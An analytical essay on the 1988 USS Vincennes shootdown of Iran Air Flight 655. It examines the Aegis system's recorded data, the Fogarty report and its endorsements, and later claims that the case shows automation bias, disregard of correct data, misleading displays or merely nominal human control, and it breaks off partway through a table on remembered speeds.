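# The USS Vincennes shootdown as evidence about automation bias and meaningful human control

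## The shootdown, the Aegis system and the surviving evidence

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a United States Navy guided-missile cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. The cruiser's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing.

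The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that linked radar, computers, displays and missile control. Its computers held correct figures for the airliner's height, speed and course throughout. Because the crew was mistaken while the system's data were accurate, the case has become a standard example in writing on automation, autonomous weapons and human oversight of artificial intelligence. Writers draw conflicting lessons from it. Some cite it to show that crews trust machines too much, and others to show that this crew ignored correct data. Still others blame the displays or argue that the captain's decision was little more than a formality.

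Most of what is known about those minutes comes from a single document, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and writers usually call the document the Fogarty report. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments, called endorsements, before the Secretary of Defense approved it. The three officers disagreed on some points. For example, Crist issued a letter of censure to one of the ship's officers, but Crowe recommended against it, and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it.

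### The Gulf in July 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. In 1987 US warships began to escort Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 of its crew. Washington then revised the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when a commander may use force. Under the new rules, Crowe wrote, commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes.

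Bandar Abbas served both civil and military aircraft. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly two or three, there from their home field at Bushehr. F-14s patrolled daily from Bandar Abbas from then until 2 July, when another US warship, the Halsey, warned one away. The danger to ships was less clear, since the F-14 was built to fight other aircraft. The task force's message of 26 June described the deployment as a threat to allied aircraft and did not mention ships. Intelligence officers had no record of F-14s dropping bombs, but told the Vincennes that Iran could modify them to do so. They had also warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

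On the morning of 3 July the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported thirteen armed Iranian speedboats among merchant shipping, and the Vincennes went north to help. At 0615Z (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran) the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired on them. The two warships closed on the boats, obtained permission to engage and opened fire at 0643Z, four minutes before the airliner took off. At 0650Z a round jammed in the Vincennes's forward gun. To keep the after gun pointing at the boats, the officer running the surface fight put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the darkened room from which the captain and his watch team fought the ship. The gunfire continued until 0703Z, several minutes after the missiles hit the airliner.

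### What Aegis did, and who used it

Aegis found aircraft and ships by radar and kept a running file on each contact. It passed those files automatically to other ships over a data link, displayed the results on screens and controlled the missiles. Crowe wrote that its main strengths were its long range, quick reaction and ability to follow many targets at once. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked the same to them. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that identifying them remained "a matter for human judgment".

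The crew could also load standing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, for the computers to apply without further orders. One rule in force that day made the system query the transponder of every contact once a minute. Another labelled contacts as assumed enemies if they flew extremely high and faster than 1,150 knots, which excluded any airliner. The hostile label on Flight 655 therefore came from a console operator, who marked the contact "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, following a task force order that covered every track originating in Iran. A third set of rules was supposed to alert operators to inbound aircraft at certain distances. The Fogarty report records that no contact set off these alerts during the engagement. It does not explain why, although the distances it prints, 45 to 55 miles and 15 to 30 miles, seem to cover the airliner's path.

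The crew relied heavily on IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code, to identify aircraft. Only military aircraft use Modes I, II and IV, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Mode C, an addition to Mode III, reports the aircraft's altitude. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck. The ship had intelligence linking Mode II replies with the code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. A Mode III reply did not prove that an aircraft was civil, because Iranian military aircraft had used every mode. They had also sometimes followed the commercial air routes.

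Each contact also had a track number, which the computers and crew used to refer to it. The Vincennes first entered Flight 655 as 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. Within about a minute, the Vincennes's system had matched the two entries and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British warship Manchester sent out 4474 over the data link as the number for a friendly military aircraft at least 100 miles to the south-east.

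The crew saw this information on two main kinds of display. When an operator selected a track, a small screen on the console, the character read-out, listed its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, bearing and range. The captain and his senior officers faced the large screen display, four panels each 42 inches square, which showed a shared map of the area. The map had a symbol for each contact, a line for its speed and heading, outlines of coasts and air lanes, and short labels that an operator typed in. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to compare successive altitude figures on a character read-out. Some operators also had a remote control indicator, a panel showing IFF replies that the system had not necessarily matched to any track.

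Captain Will Rogers commanded the Vincennes and, by the end of the engagement, also had tactical control of the Montgomery and the Sides. His air-warfare adviser, known by the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", sat at his left. The adviser was responsible for following the air picture, assessing threats, recommending action and keeping the task force commander in Bahrain informed by radio. Only Rogers and the tactical action officer, who was handling the fight with the boats, had authority to release weapons.

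Two of the console operators matter for the later arguments. The identification supervisor was responsible for identifying each air contact. The tactical information coordinator handled the exchange of track data between ships, and on 3 July he also called out the approaching aircraft's range and altitude over an internal voice circuit to the officers around the captain. A junior officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, nominally directed the air-warfare team. Fogarty identified this as the only post on the team not held by someone experienced and qualified, and Rogers's changes to the watch for service in the Gulf had left this officer working largely as another console operator.

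### Seven minutes

The ship's recorded data give this track for the airliner:

| Time (Z) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647, first detection | 47 | 900 | not stated |
| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 |
| 0652 | 22 | 9,200 | about 360 |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 |
| 0654:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 |
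| 0654:22, missile launch | 10 | 12,950 | 385 |
| 0654:43, impact | 8 | 13,500 | 383 |

Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time (0647Z), 27 minutes late. It was cleared to climb to 14,000 feet along Amber 59, a civil air route 20 miles wide on that stretch. The cruiser's radar detected it over the runway. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable he kept at his console. The only other suspect aircraft in the system was an Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 60 miles to the west, whose crew answered a challenge and promised to stay clear.

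At 0649Z, the Vincennes began to warn the airliner on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one. There were five warnings on the military channel and four on the civil one over the whole engagement, and nobody replied. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, was probably not listening to the distress channel.

At 0650Z the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100 and announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuits. Many in the room remembered hearing of an F-14. Some believed the first report came from the ship's signals-intelligence compartment, but the man on watch there denied sending it. The Aegis system's own file on the track contained only the civil code. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II reply, because atmospheric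 conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, but he did not establish the source. Before 0651Z an operator had labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screen, and the adviser had reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force.

At 0651Z, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the adviser told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about this time, an officer in the combat information center noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", using the Navy's term for commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

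At 0652Z the aircraft was 20 miles from the ship, and Rogers held his fire. According to Crist, he waited because no radar emission from the aircraft had confirmed that it was a fighter. Instead of firing, the ship was to turn a fire-control radar on the aircraft. A fighter pilot's warning equipment might detect the beam, but airliners do not normally carry such equipment.

At 0653Z the Sides broadcast the last civil warning, when the aircraft was 15 to 16 miles from the Vincennes. The captain of the Sides had already judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to the P-3. Aboard the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. By Crowe's account, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first of these reports and the decision to fire. Fogarty placed the decision in the second half of the same minute.

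Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. The ship began launching two missiles at 0654:22Z, and the first struck the airliner 21 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and eight miles from the ship. The airliner was then 3.35 miles west of the centreline of its route, well inside the route's boundary. It fell into the sea about six and a half miles east of Hengham Island.

### The tapes, the radio recordings and the witnesses

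The firmest evidence is a set of magnetic tapes from the computers that ran the radar, the track files and the weapons. A courier took them off the ship on 5 July, and analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the data. They lost less than one per cent of the data on one tape and considered the lost data non-critical. The head of the centre's Aegis office rated the quality "as good as any data they have ever worked with". The tapes record the position, speed and altitude of each contact second by second. They also record the IFF replies that the system had matched to each contact and the messages that passed over the data link.

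The tapes also record each button press at many of the consoles. The missile supervisor, for instance, requested a guidance radar more than twenty times. The anti-air warfare coordinator pressed "ENGAGE" four times when the system required him to choose a weapon, and he found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Independent evidence supports the tapes on the airliner's altitude. The ship's radar and the aircraft's own transponder both show a steady climb, although they differ by about 600 feet at the end, and witnesses on the Sides also remembered the aircraft rising.

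The analysts could not extract data from the part of Aegis that drove the command displays, so nobody can reconstruct what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. Crist wrote that a glance at the read-out in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing, and that the adviser made no attempt to check. The tapes support the claim about the read-out, since the system held the right altitude, but the claim that the adviser did not check rests on his own testimony. The Mode II reply that the identification supervisor reported seeing is not on the tapes. Its absence does not show that he imagined it, because his indicator could display replies that the system had not matched to a track. Two other crew members said that they had seen the same code.

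A tape recorder captured the ship's external radio circuits, including the civil distress channel and the link to the task force, and a portable machine recorded the military distress channel. In the recorded warnings, broadcast between 0649Z and 0652Z, the operators read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, so people aboard the Vincennes were reading out figures for a climbing aircraft until about two minutes before the launch. The report's list of recorded channels does not include the internal circuits, over which the tactical information coordinator reported to the command area. Accounts of what he said about altitude, and when, come from memory.

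The crew gave those accounts in the days after they learned what they had hit. Fogarty's team began interviews on 6 July and held formal hearings in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July. The accounts conflict with the tapes and with one another. One operator put the aircraft at 7,700 feet when it was 15 miles away, but the system showed it at 11,000 feet at that point. Another remembered it starting to descend between 25 and 20 miles away, when it was still climbing and most of his colleagues had noticed no descent. Crowe observed that three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but he doubted that they had all reached that belief independently.

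This divergence led Fogarty to ask for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. The phrase "scenario fulfilment" comes from their statement. It means that a person fits new information to the situation he already expects and misperceives what does not fit. Crist quoted their tentative wording, that the concept "could seem as applying in this case". Fogarty was similarly tentative, writing that stress and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". Much of the later literature repeats the diagnosis without the hedge. The diagnosis was an expert opinion formed after the event, and no measurement made on the day supports or contradicts it.

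Iran did not give the investigators the flight recorder, the wreckage or a passenger list, and the other US ships had no data tapes.

The timings also need care, because the report underlines the events taken from the tapes and warns that some of the other times are estimates. Crist wrote that seven minutes and five seconds separated detection from the decision to fire. But the timeline allows only seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact, which came 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, so the interval from detection to the key was nearer six and a half minutes. The report also puts the aircraft at about 15 miles at 0653:45 and at 12 miles 15 seconds later, although it was covering less than seven miles a minute. Differences of ten seconds matter because the false reports of descent began less than half a minute before the decision.

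The U.S. Department of Defense first released a version of the report with the weapons doctrine and almost all of the rules of engagement removed. A fuller version, declassified later, restores much of that text, along with the exact second of the key turn and of the launch. Parts of the doctrine remain blacked out, so nobody outside the Navy can say precisely what the crew had instructed the computers to do. The fuller version also blacks out the distance from which an F-14 would have had to drop its bombs, which the first version gives as two nautical miles.

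### The first account and its correction

At 0719Z the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and the task force passed this on as a confirmed kill. By 1445Z the staff in Bahrain knew that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. A fuller message from the ship, timed at 1630Z, still described an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with the Mode II code of an F-14. Crowe told reporters at the Pentagon the same day that the aircraft had been descending at about 450 knots and was outside the commercial air corridor.

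The investigation contradicted all of this within weeks. Flight 655 had never descended before the missiles hit it. Its speed at impact was 383 knots, a little above the usual climbing speed of an Airbus and within the range at which Iranian F-14s flew their patrols, so an accurate speed reading would not have settled the aircraft's identity. It had stayed inside its corridor, which Crowe accepted was a known commercial one in his endorsement of 18 August. He now stressed that the aircraft had been three or four miles off the centreline, whereas the Vincennes was used to seeing airliners on it, and he added that an attacker might choose to fly in such a corridor anyway.

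Fogarty could account for one of the wrong numbers. The tapes show the aircraft at about 7,800 feet some 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. He used this to explain one supervisor's recollection, but several others gave the same height, and one of them said he had heard it after the shot. The figure may well have spread through the room and into the ship's message, which would explain the number in the first account. But it would not explain why the tactical information coordinator had reported a descent before anyone fired, a misreading Crowe called "by far the most puzzling mistake".

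Another correction took longer to become public. The crew's warnings to the airliner had repeatedly described the Vincennes as operating in international waters, but the fuller version of the Fogarty report contains a one-line finding that the ship entered Iran's territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats. The more heavily censored version has an empty bracket in place of that line.

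## How the shootdown came to be cited as a lesson about automation

### Whether Aegis had failed

In July 1988 the Pentagon and the press spoke as if the ship's equipment had identified the aircraft. Crowe told the public that "electronic indications" pointed to an F-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published after Fogarty's findings came out. Rogers said he had taken the aircraft for a fighter because of the information the system gave him. Because the aircraft was an airliner, reporters asked whether Aegis had broken down.

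The question carried some weight because the ship's main radar had recently malfunctioned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, the Pentagon confirmed on 7 July that the radar had not worked properly for at least 16 days, until the crew repaired it on 6 June with a part flown to the Gulf of Oman. The Pentagon called this a "minor degradation".

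The investigation found no sign that the fault had returned. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists weekly radar tests that showed no significant degradation. According to the report, the pilot told controllers in his last position report, at about 0654Z, that he was passing 12,000 feet, and the ship's tapes recorded 12,370 feet at that moment. That July, technicians found a fault in a different component, the antenna that sends IFF queries and receives the replies. One of its 16 phase shifters, the parts that steer the beam, had no output, and another was weak. Fogarty wrote that the effect was not significant but could produce sporadic detections outside the main beam. He gave other explanations for the stray Mode II reply and concluded that no equipment problem had contributed to the shootdown.

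The official explanation leaked to the press before the investigators' report was released. On 3 August, unnamed defence officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*, that investigators believed the equipment had apparently worked and that men under stress in their first combat had misinterpreted what it showed. Time magazine covered the same leaks and reported that some people in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming its sailors to shield Aegis, on which the defence of its 14 carrier battle groups depended. A congressional aide told the magazine, "The Navy has to protect the Aegis."

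The Navy had that motive, and it also held nearly all of the evidence. But the tapes, the pilot's report and the recollections of witnesses on another ship all indicate that the airliner was climbing, which makes a cover-up of false radar data unlikely. Time also reported critics' complaints that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately and that the system suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. The tapes don't show whether these critics were right. Fogarty's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" doesn't refute them either, because a system can function as designed in a place it was not designed for.

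Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci presented the findings with Crowe on 19 August. They said the crew had made mistakes under the stress of combat but nobody had been negligent. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the findings had exonerated Aegis. But according to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci announced at the same briefing that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The plan to modify the displays left open whether the system had contributed to the accident.

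The written report has the same two sides. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had used the combat system as his only source of tactical information, he "might not have engaged". In his endorsement, Crowe asked for "additional human engineering" on the displays. He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia. He wrote that, to their "inexperienced eyes", the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

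By September members of Congress were connecting the case with weapons in general. An index entry to the Congressional Record, GovInfo's *VINCENNES (U.S.S.)*, lists Senate remarks of 22 September on the reliability of weapons systems and, on the next page of the Record, an article titled "What if the Vincennes Had Been Star Wars?" The title compared the cruiser with the Reagan administration's planned shield against nuclear missiles, nicknamed "Star Wars", a much larger defence that would also have had only minutes to act. The same entry lists a House tribute to the ship's captain and crew on 14 July, five days before Fogarty closed his hearings.

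### Stress, displays and software

Some later writers discussed the shootdown with little emphasis on the computer. A chapter on thinking under stress in the National Research Council's *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995) cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens's suggestion that stress "may have played" a role. The chapter compares the shootdown with the crash of an airliner at Dryden, Ontario, in March 1989. According to a study by the psychologist Robert Helmreich, time pressure and other stresses probably led the pilots at Dryden to make fatal decisions about de-icing and departure. The two cases are comparable because both crews had to judge quickly under strain, although the de-icing decision did not depend on a combat computer.

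Others focused on the ship's sophistication. In *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus*, Chiu (1990) called the Vincennes the most sophisticated ship in the world and asked how such a tragedy could happen. The article's subtitle, "the perils of offensive technology", indicates that Chiu looked for the answer in the technology itself.

Crowe's worry about the displays also appears in writing for general readers. The book *Moths to the Flame* introduces the case by remarking that often "the emotionless computer is right but its displays are badly designed", so that officers in battle are likely to misread it. Scientific American included the Vincennes control system in a discussion of bad interfaces that also covers the Apple Watch. Such accounts assume that the computer had the right answer, and they shift the blame from the sailors to the people who designed their screens.

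*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the cause further back, to how armed forces buy and develop software. Its four cases are the Vincennes, the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the collision of the destroyer McCain in 2017, and the performance of software during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The argument is compatible with the complaint about displays, since a poor display may result from poor contact between software developers and users. But it focuses on procurement offices and contractors, which received little attention in the 1988 investigation or the press.

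### Robots and autonomous weapons

A stronger claim about the machine appears in writing on military robots. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop*, an article about the research for his book *Wired for War*, disputed the common assurance that a human will always remain "in the loop", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to firing at it. Singer thought people had begun to leave the loop long before anyone armed a robot. His early examples are the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when a bomber should release its bombs, and a B-52 over Iraq whose navigation computer opened the bomb doors and dropped the weapons.

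Aegis is Singer's example at sea. He described four modes of operation:

- In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot.
- In "automatic special" mode, people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out.
- In automatic mode, the system works without its operators, although they still receive its data.
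- In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

People can override Aegis in any of these modes, but Singer argued that this often makes little difference. On 3 July, he wrote, the system was in semi-automatic mode, its least autonomous setting. It showed the airliner with an icon "that made it seem to be an Iranian F-14", and hence an "Assumed Enemy". The crew had hard data showing otherwise but "trusted what the computer was telling them more", and none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge it. Singer concluded that the humans had "only veto power", which they were unwilling to use against a computer whose judgement they thought better than their own.

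Parts of this account conflict with the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. One officer did challenge the identification by calling out "possible COMAIR". Crowe mentioned him, and added that nobody else in the room disputed that the aircraft was an F-14. Crowe also thought the sensors had given no clear information that it was not an F-14, whereas Singer believed the data plainly showed a civilian flight. The truth is somewhere between these two views, because a steady climb and a Mode III code were consistent with an airliner but did not rule out a fighter.

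Singer also wrote that the Vincennes's crew could fire without asking senior officers only because the Navy trusted ships with Aegis more than ships without it. But the rules of engagement authorised all on-scene commanders, not just those on Aegis ships, to declare a force hostile when they had to defend themselves at once and had no time to consult superiors. In any case, the crew did ask the task force commander, and he agreed.

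Immediately after discussing the Vincennes, Singer described "much the same scenario" involving Patriot batteries in 2003. By his account, the systems classified allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets, and their crews had a few seconds to decide. If his description of the Patriot is right, the two cases differ on the point that matters most to his argument, because people made the classification in 1988. Readers who see the Vincennes first, followed by the Patriot, will probably assume that the ship's computer made the same sort of mistake. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, also puts Flight 655 first in a series of cases, in its chapter on the operator's role in targeting decisions.

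### Four claims about one crew

Most of these accounts make one or more of four claims about the crew and the machine.

Singer's main point is that the crew trusted the machine too much. Rogers gave an early version of this account, without the criticism, when he said that he had relied on information from Aegis.

The crew disregarded correct data from the combat system. Fogarty came close to saying this when he wrote that the system's data alone might have stopped the engagement. The officials who spoke to reporters on 3 August described it more mildly, as a misreading of correct data.

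**The interface misled the crew.** Crowe raised the possibility, and writers on design have made it their whole subject.

Singer's phrase "only veto power" expresses the view that the human decision was a formality. Carlucci came close to this view when he spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the shootdown, but he meant the approach of an aircraft that did not answer warnings, not the authority of a computer.

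The claims of trust and disregard are compatible because "the machine" means something different in each. Singer meant the identification on the screen, while Fogarty meant the recorded altitude, speed and transponder code. All of this appeared on Aegis displays, so a sailor could accept the identification and overlook the altitude at the same moment. The claim about the interface is also compatible with the claim of disregard, since the interface could explain why people missed figures that were available to them.

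It is harder to establish how the claims passed from one writer to another. The National Research Council credits Wickens, but Singer named no source for his account of the incident. The wording of the airliner's first designation offers a faint clue. Fogarty and Crist gave it as "unknown assumed enemy", whereas Crowe gave it as "unidentified assumed hostile", and newspapers quoted Crowe. Singer's "Assumed Enemy" matches Fogarty and Crist, while an essay on the wargaming site GrogHeads has "assumed hostile", as Crowe did. Since the Pentagon released the officers' comments together, these matches cannot show which document either writer had read, or whether he took the phrase from someone else.

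The table covers the accounts whose basis is reasonably clear.

| Work | Date | Claim | Source relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | July 1988 | Trusted the machine, in Rogers's own description | Statements by Rogers and the Pentagon |
| Fogarty's findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense report | July 1988 | Disregarded the machine | Ship's tapes and testimony |
| Los Angeles Times | 3 August 1988 | Disregarded the machine, by misreading it | Unnamed defence officials |
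| Time | August 1988 | Disregarded the machine, with doubts about whether Aegis suited the Gulf | Leaks from the investigation, critics and a congressional aide |
| Crowe's endorsement, in the U.S. Department of Defense report | August 1988 | The interface gave too little help | Fogarty's findings and a visit to an Aegis mock-up |
| National Research Council | 1995 | None of the four; stress impaired judgement | Wickens |
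| Singer | 2009 | Trusted the machine; the human was a formality | None named for the incident |

### Who labelled the airliner

Two factual errors recur in these accounts, and both attribute a person's action to the computer. One is that Aegis classified the aircraft as an F-14. Time assumed this in August 1988, when it asked how a network of radar and computers could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. Singer repeats the assumption in his description of the icon.

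Two crew members identified the aircraft as an F-14. The identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 after reading a Mode II reply, and another operator typed "F-14" onto the large screen display. The Los Angeles Times reported that Fogarty had found no evidence of military transponder signals. The airliner sent none, but Crist accepted that the ship had received a Mode II signal from somewhere.

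The wording of the official accounts may have encouraged the mistake. Crist wrote that the aircraft "was entered into the system as an F-14", which made the identification "positive, authoritative". Crowe wrote that the initial designation "was changed to F-14". Neither named the person who did it, and a reader could easily suppose that the system had. The crew may have made a similar mistake in the combat information center, where the operator's text appeared on the same screen as positions that the computer had calculated.

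An operator entered the label "assumed enemy" at 0647Z, about three minutes before "F-14" appeared on the screen. The label followed a standing order, which the U.S. Department of Defense report gives as: "All tracks originating in Iran will be identified as 'unknown assumed enemy.'" The other error is to say that the computer attached this label by itself. The GrogHeads essay says the ship "automatically" identified the airliner as hostile, and Singer says the label resulted from the F-14 icon.

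The order applied regardless of what an aircraft was or how it behaved. The Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west already had the label when the airliner took off. While the missiles were in the air, an operator gave the same label to an Iranian C-130 transport that had just left the same airfield as the airliner.

The computers' own rule for assigning the label could not have covered Flight 655, because it applied only to unidentified contacts at least 30 miles away, flying at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The tapes also record that the system designated the track "tactically significant" at 0648Z. It is unclear whether a computer rule or an operator's action prompted that entry, but it did not identify the aircraft type or mark the track as hostile.

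Crowe thought the "assumed enemy" label would have been enough to put the aircraft in danger, so the label's origin matters. Even without the F-14 report, he wrote, the contact would have kept that label, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The label did not by itself authorize firing. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a commander declared an aircraft hostile, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. But the label meant that the crew started by presuming the aircraft was hostile and had to find reasons to think otherwise.

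An order of this kind resembles automation in that nobody judged the individual aircraft before labelling it. But naval officers wrote the order, and their superiors could change it without touching the software. In his endorsement of 5 August, Crist committed to changing it, objecting to the instruction that "all" tracks from Iran should receive the label. He then mentioned the criteria for marking an aircraft as commercial, but censors blacked out the rest of that sentence.

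## Interface-induced error: what the displays showed and hid

Sailors attached both labels to the airliner, but they worked from panels and screens that engineers had designed years earlier. An error is interface-induced when the equipment holds correct data but displays, labels or retrieves it in a way that makes a mistake likely.

Interface-induced error differs from a sensor failure, such as a radar measuring the wrong height, and from bad data, such as a computer filing a correct reading under the wrong aircraft. It is harder to distinguish from plain misreading, because in both cases the equipment has the right figure and a person gets it wrong. The error is interface-induced if a reasonable alternative design would have made it rarer.

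A writer who blames the displays on the Vincennes has to show that the data were correct, that the design made the mistake likely, and that the mistake mattered. The tapes establish that the data were correct. The other two points depend on how the crew retrieved the data, and writers have pointed to three weaknesses in the equipment.

### A query aimed at the airfield

The identification supervisor read IFF replies on the remote control indicator, a panel with a range gate, a setting that limited it to replies from one area. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, so the gate lay over the airfield. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airfield, and he had to move it by hand to keep querying the airliner.

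Fogarty's suggestion that the Mode II code came from a military aircraft on the ground depends on this gate. If the weather let a reply from a parked C-130, F-4 or F-14 reach the ship, the panel would have shown it while the supervisor had the airliner selected.

Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached a stray reply to the wrong aircraft in this way, but the timing fits only roughly. If the supervisor selected the airliner at take-off, the 90 seconds ended at about 0649Z, and according to the timeline he announced an F-14 at 0650Z. Either he saw the code before 0650Z, or he left the gate over the airfield for more than 90 seconds. By 0650Z the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than the runway was.

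This weakness fits the definition best of the three. An operator who sees his selection symbol follow an aircraft will easily assume that his queries follow it too. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to tie the gate to the selected track. He also asked for a review of Aegis IFF operator training, so he evidently thought better knowledge of the panel would have helped as well.

The gate cannot explain every report of Mode II. One air controller remembered seeing the code on his character read-out, although the system's file on the track held only Mode III. Fogarty mentioned an Iranian C-130 that took off as the ship launched its missiles. It was answering in Mode I with the code 11, which resembles Mode II with the code 1100. This signal came too late to explain the announcement, but it may have affected what people remembered.

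The effect of the mistake is less clear. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, which was correct. He still believed the aircraft was an F-14, perhaps because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. Crist thought the announcement had convinced the air-warfare team, but Crowe did not consider it a critical error.

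### Altitude on the small screens

Fogarty called altitude "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Yet the large screens that the senior officers shared continuously displayed the false "F-14" label and did not show that the aircraft was climbing.

The character read-outs showed altitude only for a selected track. According to Crist, Rogers kept the Iranian boats selected on his own read-out throughout, so it would not have shown the airliner's altitude. Rogers also generally made little use of the read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it.

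Even an operator who had selected the airliner had to compare successive altitude figures to see that it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had foreseen this problem in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. According to *Machine Failing*, he pressed for an indicator showing how fast a contact's altitude was changing, and argued about it with his boss to the point of screaming. He lost, and operators had to work out the change in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator.

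The shared screens did not show altitude, so the captain heard the figures by voice. The internal voice circuit was crowded, and its quality deteriorated so much during the engagement that the crew had to switch between two channels. Fogarty asked the Navy to find the cause. A listener who doubted a spoken report also could not look back at it, as he could at a screen.

Fogarty suggested two ways this arrangement could have produced the false reports of descent. The tactical information coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he might have swapped the two figures on his read-out. In the last minute the range fell from 15 miles towards 10 while the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to nearly 13,000. The numbers were therefore close together, and a range mistaken for an altitude in thousands of feet would have indicated a descent.

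The coordinator's account fits this explanation well. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate he would have seen if he had mistaken range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet. The match is suggestive, though it relies on testimony from a man whose other recollections were inaccurate. Crist rejected the idea that the coordinator had been reading from the screen and preferred the psychiatrist's explanation.

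If the coordinator did swap the figures, the interface induced the mistake only if the read-out's layout encouraged it, which Fogarty did not examine. The case against the large screens is stronger because they lacked the climb-or-descent indicator that Crowe later asked for. It would have shown everyone watching that the aircraft was climbing while the spoken reports had it descending.

The crew had set up the large screen in front of the air-warfare adviser to show the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line, so an airliner three miles from the centre appeared to be off the route. The system let operators draw air lanes and areas, so the crew could have shown the full width without changing the software.

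### One number, two aircraft

The third weakness was the reuse of the airliner's first track number. After the cruiser's computers replaced 4474 with 4131, they sent the other ships an instruction to drop the old number, and at 0651Z the Manchester used it for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone aboard the Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could call up the wrong aircraft.

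The tapes record that one operator did select 4474 for five seconds during the minute beginning at 0652Z, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The system dropped the number 40 seconds later. The report does not record why he selected it or whether he told anyone what he saw.

Several people later remembered speeds close to the jet's:

| Source | Moment described | Speed (knots) |
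|---|---|---|
| Tapes, for the airliner | 16 to 10 miles from the ship | 371 to 385 |
| Tapes, for the jet | 0652Z | 448 |
| Identification supervisor, from memory | about a minute before launch | 445 |
| Operator on the civil distress channel, from memory | 0653Z | 450 |
| The Vincennes's message of 1630Z | the engagement | 445 |
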